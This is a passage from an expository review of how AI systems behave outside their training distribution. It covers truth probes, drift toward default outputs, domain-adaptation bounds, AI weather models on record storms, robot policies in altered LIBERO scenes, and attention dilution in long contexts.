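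where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Text unlike the training data should have a high perplexity.

A probe trained on ordinary statements may fail on misspelled ones because it no longer fits, even though a new probe could still find the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that truth probes can fail in this way while the truth remains linearly recoverable. Haller and colleagues therefore trained new probes on each set of altered statements and tested them on other statements altered in the same way. If a new probe fails too, the fault probably lies in the representation. The researchers used a linear probe and a small neural network, as well as P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible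 replies.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the four datasets, the neural-network probe started with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.98. AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that decline for the neural-network probe in standardised units, which are useful for comparison but don't convert directly into points of AUC.

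| Statements | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.43 | −1.53 | −0.07 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.46 | −2.22 | −0.10 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.77 | −1.77 | −0.05 |
| MMLU | −1.76 | −5.30 | +0.29 |

Haller and colleagues also repeated the test using only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in the original wording. The AUC was higher for these questions, but it fell about as fast as it did for the full set (slopes of −0.67 and −0.53, respectively). Answering a question correctly in its original wording therefore did not indicate that the model's representation would remain reliable when the wording changed.

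Model size had opposite effects on different measures. Among the Llama models, the largest had by far the steepest decline on the neural-network probe but the gentlest on P(True), where its slope on True-False was −0.37, compared with −0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.71 for the 3-billion-parameter one. The comparison is hard to interpret because each model's decline is plotted against its own perplexity, and the same typing error can raise perplexity by different amounts in different models.

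A slope can also be flat because the AUC started low and had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues excluded the 1-billion Llama model from their size comparison because its AUC started at only 0.59. The same caution applies to some of their other results. Electrical engineering looks like a stable topic, with a slope of −0.20, but its AUC started at only 0.64. High-school US history started at 0.81 and had a slope of −1.80. For Gemma-3 4B, the linear probe's slope was 0.00 on all four datasets, which looks more like a probe that never learned to separate the statements than like perfect stability.

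Perplexity is a rough guide to unfamiliarity. For one OLMo model, whose training data are public, the researchers counted how often six-token sequences from the statements appeared in those data. These counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Translation lowered AUC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the activation probes, but it lowered the AUC of P(True). Topics with low perplexity, which the training data presumably covered well, were not more stable than others, so the training data also explain less than one might expect. Some of the steepest declines were in history topics, whose questions were about ten times as long as those in sociology.

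Some of the drop in AUC may have causes other than lost knowledge. For example, a typing error in a date can make a true statement false. The probes also read only the final token's activation, at whichever layer had worked best for the original statements, so they would miss information that had moved to other tokens or layers. The models are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, and the trends with size are inconsistent, so the results don't predict how those systems would behave. Haller and colleagues think that unstable representations probably help explain why rewording changes benchmark scores, but they didn't test whether the statements with the weakest representations were the ones whose answers changed.

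Some of a model's representations of truth may also survive unfamiliar inputs while others fail. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models hold several truth directions at once, some general and some specific to one kind of statement, and that post-training rearranges them. However, post-training made little difference in Haller and colleagues' one matched pair, where OLMo 7B had a True-False slope of −1.45 before it and −1.37 after.

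### Signals that fade

When an input is very strange, a network's output often drifts towards one particular default. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, identified this default as the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. In symbols, it is the constant f that minimises the average training loss,

(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where L is the loss and the yᵢ are the training labels. For a classifier trained on 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% birds, the default is to give those three probabilities for every picture. For a network that predicts a number and trains on squared error, it is the average label.

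Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. The shifts included photographs replaced by sketches, skin images from patients in other countries, and blurred faces. They scored how unfamiliar each new set was by training a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier couldn't tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. As the score rose, the outputs moved closer to the default under all three training objectives. The evidence from text is more limited, because it comes from one set of Amazon reviews and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger.

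Learned representations seem to fail on unfamiliar inputs because the later layers respond only to the few directions in activation space that mattered in training. Suppose a layer multiplies the first number of a two-number activation by 2, ignores the second and adds a constant, called a bias, of 0.3. A familiar input with the activation (3, 0.5) produces 6.3. An unfamiliar input with the activation (0.5, 3) has the same length but produces only 1.3. After several such layers, little of the unfamiliar input remains, and the biases determine most of the output.

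Kang and colleagues found each part of this in trained networks. As they rotated handwritten digits further or added more noise to photographs, the activations overlapped less with the directions the later layers use, and the signal shrank from layer to layer. When they set the activation at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the default. They also proved that in a simplified type of deep network, only a very narrow set of directions leads to a large output.

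Whether the default is safe depends on what the network learned to predict. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a system 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, deducted 4 points for naming a wrong one, and gave 0 for abstaining. They trained one network to predict the points for each action. A guess made without seeing the picture scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the default is to abstain. This network abstained more often as the pictures got stranger. An ordinary classifier trained only to name the class almost never abstained and lost many more points on unfamiliar pictures, although the two did about equally well on familiar ones.

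An ordinary classifier can abstain if the surrounding software applies a cut-off to its confidence. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0, naming a class with probability p of being right earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. But a cut-off at 0.8 helps with unfamiliar inputs only if the network's default answer to them is an unsure one. If 98% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, the default is "healthy" with 98% confidence, which passes the cut-off. A network trained to predict rewards would fail too, because always answering "healthy" earns 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90 on average, more than abstaining. Either system would label a strange-looking scan healthy, even if the patient were ill.

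### Wild outputs and cautious ones

Many researchers had expected networks to behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and give confident wrong answers, partly because of mathematical proofs. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs about networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces go on forever. If it learns x² between −3 and 3, its slope at the right-hand edge is about 6, so at x = 10 it outputs about 51 instead of 100. In a classifier, the gap between two classes' scores can grow in the same way. Widening the gap from 1 to 10 raises the leading class's probability from 73% to 99.995%.

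Layer normalisation is a common component that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for infinitely wide networks without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Including one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the average output, taken over random starting weights, within a fixed bound. In their experiments with small networks, the outputs of networks without layer normalisation continued the trend learned at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. Transformers generally include normalisation layers, so unbounded outputs should be less of a concern for language models, although their outputs can still be wrong.

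These results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' findings because inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. The proofs concern inputs that move ever farther in one direction, eventually past any value a camera can record. A sketch or a blurred face has ordinary pixel values but unfamiliar content. Kang and colleagues saw similar patterns in networks with and without normalisation, so normalisation doesn't explain the fading.

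Representations don't always fade on unfamiliar inputs. Adversarially altered handwritten digits produced larger activations than normal digits did, and outputs farther from the default. In a network that estimated people's ages from their faces, blurring the picture weakened the signal, but adding speckled noise strengthened it and raised the predicted age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, a shortcut kept the signal strong when it should have faded. A weak representation may therefore help flag an unfamiliar input, but a strong one doesn't show that the input is familiar.

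### A limit on the damage

Theory can put an upper limit on how much accuracy a classifier loses. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier h from some class H of possible classifiers with two answers. They called the familiar setting the source and the new one the target, and proved that

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

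with a small extra allowance when d comes from a finite sample.

The source error is how often h is wrong on familiar data. The divergence term, ½d, uses the classifiers in H to measure how much the inputs differ between the two settings. It is the largest change, from one setting to the other, in how often any two of these classifiers disagree. If two spam filters in H disagree on 2% of the old mail and 12% of the new, ½d is at least 0.10. Estimating it requires emails from both settings, but no labels.

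The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier can achieve. If the best such filter is wrong on 1% of the old mail and 2% of the new, λ is 0.03. If the divergence term is 0.10, a filter with a source error of 5% would then have a target error of at most 18%.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best shared classifier. Whenever h is wrong on a new email, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on new mail. That rate is at most ½d higher than on old mail. On old mail, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

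Familiar data alone isn't enough to determine λ, because λ depends on the correct labels in the new setting. If "cat" and "dog" swap meanings there, which is an extreme concept shift, a classifier that is perfect on the source has a target error of 1 (100%). Its source error is 0, and d is also 0 because the inputs are identical. All of the error is therefore accounted for by λ, which equals 1 because any classifier that labels a picture correctly in one setting mislabels it in the other. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ wouldn't need to borrow a classifier from the source. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), bounds of this family inevitably contain such a term.

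Even where λ is small, the bound can be too loose to use as a forecast. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. Classifiers trained on products more distant from clothing made more errors, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound would have allowed a classifier worse than a coin toss. The bound is even looser for large networks, because a very flexible class will contain pairs of classifiers that agree on nearly all familiar inputs and disagree on nearly all unfamiliar ones. Real networks usually do better than the worst case, as the regular lines in Miller and colleagues' plots suggest. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that networks trained on scientific problems often generalise well to inputs much farther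 from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply.

The bound also helps show the limits of internal stability. We can apply it to a network by treating the activations as the inputs and h as the final step that turns them into a prediction. If the activations look much the same in both settings, d is small. But d would also be 0 for a network that gave every input the same activation. With two equally common classes, the best shared classifier for that network would be wrong half the time in each setting, so λ would be 1. For the total to be small, the activations must also keep the information that determines the right answer in the new setting.

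### Variables missing from the representation

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens when that information is missing. Some of it was never in the text, such as what the writer intended or who labelled the example, and some is in the text but not in the model's representation.

Such gaps undermine reweighting familiar examples, a standard way to forecast performance without labels from the new setting. If geometry problems are twice as common in the new setting, each familiar geometry problem counts double. This works only if the representation captures every difference between the settings that affects performance. Suppose a model solves 90% of routine problems and 40% of problems with a twist, and its representation captures the topic but not the twist. If one familiar problem in ten has a twist, the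 model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. If half the new problems have a twist and the mix of topics stays the same, the reweighted forecast is still 85%, but the true score is 65%.

Lin and colleagues derived a limit on this kind of error. Apart from quantities that can be estimated from the data, the limit depends on the product of three factors: how much the missing variables would help predict the model's loss, how much they would help tell the two settings apart, and how closely those two effects coincide. If any factor is zero, the missing variables cause no error in the forecast. Like λ, these factors can't be estimated from familiar data, so researchers have to assume plausible values or infer them from labelled results in the new setting.

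The researchers tested GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on competition mathematics. The familiar problems came from the MATH benchmark and the new ones from MATH-Perturb, which has a simple version that changes surface details such as the numbers and a hard version that changes the underlying logic. A reweighted forecast was too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the hard one. Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training, so memorised answers may account for part of the gap. Whether a problem was in the training data is a variable that the problem's text doesn't contain.

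They also trained two simple models, one to rate how positive a sentence is and one to detect hate speech, to do well under an assumed worst case. Performance in the new setting improved at first as they assumed that missing variables had a stronger effect, then declined when the assumption became too pessimistic.

In the mathematics test, the researchers compared several ways of representing the problems, including word-count dictionaries, older models such as BERT, and GPT-4.1 itself. Missing variables mattered much more for the hard version than for the simple one, and GPT-4.1 was the least affected. In most of the weaker representations, the original and hard problems overlapped almost completely, even though the logic had changed. A model with such representations would have looked very stable if stability were measured by how far its representations moved.

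## How do weather models and robots cope with conditions outside their training?

Weather forecasts and robot tasks are good tests of how AI systems handle unfamiliar conditions, because anyone can check whether a storm reached a given strength or a robot put a bowl on a plate. In both fields, systems that did very well on the standard tests failed badly under some new conditions.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

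A conventional weather model solves physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state at points on a global grid. Using each output as the next input extends the forecast to several days. Most of these networks train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

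Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn how strong storms behave from data on weak ones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers created artificial ones by removing strong storms from the training data of the network FourCastNet.

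They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they removed the samples in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This cut a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms. For comparison, they trained control networks on a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms, and others on the full data. Two more training sets left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five sets, 25 in all.

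The test used 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, the study's threshold for Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from the full-data and control networks predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, it stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

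The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began with a weak storm, the networks trained without strong storms predicted about a day of strengthening, which then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. When it began with a storm past that limit, they predicted that the storm would weaken. This resembles the drift towards a default output that Kang and colleagues found, except that the forecasts returned to the range of their training data instead of to one constant value. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation was becoming unstable.

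Standard scores did not reveal the problem, because all these networks were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms. They also predicted the tracks of the strongest storms about equally well, since a storm's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

### Experience from another ocean

The networks trained without strong storms from one ocean forecast that ocean's storms much better than the networks trained without strong storms from any ocean. They forecast strengthening for every storm tested, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on the full data. They may have done worse on the other ten because the western Pacific supplied about half the strong storms in the full data, which left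 them fewer to learn from.

Examples of low pressure alone were not enough for this transfer. The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical storms draw it from the heat released by condensing water, and the two kinds also differ in how pressure relates to wind. A new storm was therefore unfamiliar if the training data contained no strong storm of the same physical kind.

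Google's GraphCast model forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies to this case the idea that a model can learn from similar events in other regions. Weather that breaks a local record can be less unfamiliar to a global model than it seems to people who live there.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Away from the surface, the winds circling a storm should roughly satisfy

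g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward pull of the pressure difference then balances the outward effects of the storm's spin and the Earth's. ERA5's storms obeyed this law, but within about 200 km of the centre the forecasts did not. The networks that forecast Category 5 storms well broke it about as much as those that failed, so checking the balance would not have identified the unreliable ones.

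The experiment covered one fairly old model and one type of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same limit because those models learn in a similar way, but they did not test any of them.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real records instead of removing data. They defined a record as any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, although one heatwave could set records at many neighbouring grid points.

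The study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

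Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair. These AI models give a single forecast and train on squared error, which rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures form a bell curve around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The best forecast under squared error is 38°C. The temperature exceeds the record in 16% of such cases and averages about 41°C in them, so even a perfect forecast of the average looks about three degrees too low when a record is broken.

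Averaging does not fully explain HRES's advantage. A single outcome drawn at random from the same bell curve would also average 38°C on record days, and its scatter would add to the error. HRES's forecasts may have contained information about the records that the AI forecasts lacked, or HRES may have predicted extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues tested the second possibility by selecting cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still did better. But Wessel and colleagues cite other studies in which single AI forecasts, after statistical correction, contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones.

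An ensemble is a set of forecasts meant to represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

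Much of that gap arose because the physics-based ensemble's forecasts covered too narrow a range. A standard statistical correction reduced its missed records to 9–16%. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble's, compared with 14% better for the corrected ensemble.

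These results make it unlikely that AI models generally fail on record heat, but the results do not cover cold or wind. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now also testing recent AI ensembles.

### The 2026 hurricane season

Through 6 September of the 2026 hurricane season, the five-day track forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that when Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, DeepMind's forecasts three days ahead were within a few hours of the landfall time. The main European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late and too far west.

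This success is compatible with the failures Sun and colleagues found, partly because forecasting a storm's track is a different problem from forecasting its strength. DeepMind's forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in other AI ensembles. One of them, FGN, forecast storm positions better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds.

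Low values in the training data help explain that underestimate. ERA5 and similar datasets divide the world into cells about 28 km wide, which are too coarse to capture the strongest winds near a storm's centre. A model can therefore reproduce its training data accurately and still underestimate the real storm's strength.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepMind trained a model on both global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The storm database is only about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of weather data, but it contains observed peak winds. Over 2023–2024, the model's average error in storm position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European physics-based ensemble. Its error in wind speed three days ahead was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised American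 hurricane model.

Alet and colleagues at DeepMind conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extremes. They credit the extra storm data and ensemble training, which avoids averaging away the peaks. Sun and colleagues had removed strong storms from the training data, whereas DeepMind added better information about them. Both findings suggest that a model's performance on extremes depends heavily on the strong storms in its training data.

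The 2026 storms were also within the range of the historical record. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) lists three Category 5 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. Hurricane Polo had the lowest pressure, 892 hPa, second in that region to Hurricane Patricia in 2015. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026) describes Melissa, which DeepMind's model helped to forecast in 2025, as the strongest hurricane on record to strike Jamaica, but equally strong storms had occurred elsewhere. Good forecasts that season therefore don't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any on record. Testing this would require repeating the removal experiment with DeepMind's model.

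A storm's track can also be unfamiliar. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare, sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

Standard weather scores average over the whole globe, so they are a poor measure of performance in such cases. Chalumeau and colleagues note that tropical storms occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's error doubled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere, its average error would rise by about 0.5%.

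### Robot policies in altered scenes

A robot policy is the network that chooses a robot's movements. The policies in this research are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each task in LIBERO's standard test has the same instruction, objects and background as a training task, and that the object positions differ too little to notice. A policy can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

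Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies while changing one aspect of the task at a time:

- They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees.
- They started the robot arm in a different pose.
- They added unrelated objects or moved the target object.
- They changed the light's colour and direction, the highlights and the shadows.
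- They rewrote the instruction to be longer and more conversational, or described the object indirectly.

They also changed background textures and added image noise. The table gives success rates, in percent, for five of the policies.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Arm's start | Objects | Light | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 |
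| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 |

Scores on the original tasks were poor predictors of success in the altered scenes. Six of the ten policies scored above 94% on the original tasks, but their success rates with a moved camera ranged from 4% to 60%. π0-fast scored lower than those six on the original tasks but outperformed them all when the camera was moved. As with D'Amour and colleagues' image networks, models with similar scores on familiar inputs performed very differently on unfamiliar ones.

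A camera on the robot's wrist helped it cope with changes in lighting because the close-up view changed less than the view from across the room. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the room camera but kept the wrist camera, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, the success rate fell almost to zero.

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found that the policy succeeded less often than it would if the changes had independent effects. If one change leaves 80% of a policy's successes and another leaves 70%, independent effects would leave 56% under both. Testing each change separately would therefore make the policy look more reliable than it is.

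### Stability for the wrong reason

Rewriting the instruction lowered average success less than any other change except a new background. To check whether this reflected an understanding of language, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell substantially only on the long tasks. When they changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

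Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, a policy told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached for the empty spot. It moved in nearly the same way when they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters. A test that only rewords instructions would make the policy look stable, even though the policy also ignores changes that should alter its behaviour.

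The robot policies OpenVLA and π0 failed every time an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position in the simulator. A newer policy, π0.5, had some success up to about 0.4 units. A single success rate for "moved objects" therefore depends partly on how far the experimenters chose to move them.

### Policies that hold up better

More varied training helps, at least with the kinds of variation it includes. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful attempts in altered scenes. Its success rate across all the changes rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Part of the gain came from making the test conditions more familiar, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle a change that the new training data didn't include.

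By October 2026, the best policies had improved considerably. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on the original tasks. Its training gives more weight to errors along directions that affect the robot's actions. The policy succeeded 96.2% of the time when the starting pose changed, but new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remained difficult.

A method that helps a robot handle one kind of change may not help with another. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared two new policies with their baselines on the same 1,506 tasks. When the camera was moved, one policy succeeded on 71 tasks that its baseline failed and failed on nine that its baseline completed. The other policy's figures were 31 and 28, a net gain of only three tasks. That policy improved most when the robot started in a different state.

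*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how far each policy's performance shifts from its own level in unaltered conditions. A small drop may only mean that the policy was less successful to begin with, as with the hardened image classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested.

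## What happens as the input gets longer or more crowded?

In experiments from 2025, lengthening the input often made language models fail at problems they could otherwise solve. By late 2026 the best models rarely failed to find a passage in an input of up to a million tokens, but they still left things out when combining facts from long records.

### How attention spreads out

Tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention. Each layer has several attention units, called heads. A head turns every token's activation into three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token so far. After a fixed rescaling, these dot products are the scores s. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

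weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The head then outputs the weighted average of the values.

Suppose an answer depends on one earlier token whose score exceeds every other token's by 8. With n other tokens, that token's weight is e⁸ / (e⁸ + n), where e⁸ is about 2,981.

| Other tokens | Weight with a lead of 8 | Weight with a lead of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 94% |
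| 100,000 | 3% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

Adding text reduces the attention weight on the relevant token, even if that token's score stays the same. Researchers call this attention dilution, or dispersion. If the number of other tokens grows a hundredfold, the relevant token's score must rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, relative to theirs to keep the same weight.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution must eventually happen in any head that attends to the whole input. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token can receive a weight above e^δ / n, where n now counts all the tokens. This is because each token's weight is a fraction whose numerator is at most the exponential of the highest score, and whose denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least the exponential of the lowest score. A transformer's finite vocabulary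 limits δ even as n grows.

That limit may be too high to matter in practice. With δ = 20, e^δ is about 485 million, so the bound would not restrict an input of one million tokens. A small weight doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, since later layers can amplify a weak signal and other heads may have larger leads.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) nevertheless gives dilution as the reason for failures to find the right document among a million tokens. One remedy it studies multiplies every score by c log N, where N is the size of the collection and c is a tuned constant. A lead of g then becomes c·g·log N, and the relevant token's weight among N others becomes N^(cg) / (N^(cg) + N). That weight no longer falls with length if c·g is at least 1. Another remedy keeps only a shortlist of documents in the calculation. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*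 (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, but notes that dilution is not the only obstacle.

### Distances rarely seen in training

The softmax formula doesn't account for word order, so a transformer also needs a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. Llama and many other models use a rotary encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the difference between their rotation angles, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are.

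Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. Suppose a slow pair turns by 0.01 degrees per token, and the query's and key's arrows would point the same way without the rotation. The pair's contribution to the score is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between the arrows. At a distance of 4,000 tokens, the angle is 40 degrees and the cosine is 0.77. At 18,000 tokens, the angle is 180 degrees and the cosine is −1, so the pair subtracts from the score. In a model trained only on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, this pair would never have subtracted from the score when the arrows would otherwise align, and the weights would not have adapted to it.

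Developers now train models on longer texts, but tokens that are far apart still make up few of the pairs in training. A text of L tokens contains L − d pairs of tokens that are d apart. In a text of 32,000 tokens, 31,000 pairs are 1,000 tokens apart but only 1,000 pairs are 31,000 apart, and texts of 31,000 tokens or fewer contain no pairs that far apart. A model may therefore have had little training on distances well within its advertised context window.

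### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer input hurts a model's performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), and in a simple task of adding three of 50 listed variables. In separate runs, they asked two small open models to copy the facts and the question word for word.

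The study reports accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest loss. Its accuracy at adding variables fell from 96% to 11% when the input included 30,000 tokens of essays, though it could still copy out 83% of those problems perfectly. On MMLU, it copied out 97% of the questions perfectly with or without the essays, but its accuracy fell from 63% to 39% with them.

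Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then masked the filler, so every attention head gave it zero weight. In another test, they put the blank space before the facts to keep the facts and the question together. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Blank space | Masked filler | Blank space before the facts |
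|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding variables | 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 88% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Llama, programming | 57% | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B, adding variables | 68% | 66 | 28 | 34 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 71% | 34 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 54% | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 35% | 35 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

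Dilution is not the whole cause, because the losses also occur when the filler is masked. Masking removes the filler's terms from the softmax sum, so the relevant token has no more competitors than in the short problem, and a lead of 8 gives it the same weight as before. The remaining difference is the distance between the facts and the question. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier findings that training biases models towards some positions, which is consistent with long distances being rare in training texts.

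Distance can't explain the losses when the blank space came before the facts, because the facts were then as close to the question as in the short problem. But the heads could still attend to the blank space, so dilution may have contributed. Du and colleagues conclude that length itself does the harm, but their results fit equally well with distance and dilution as separate causes, since each of these tests removed only one of them. If the filler came first and the heads couldn't attend to it, a rotary encoding would make the calculation almost identical to the one for the short problem, and the loss should nearly vanish.

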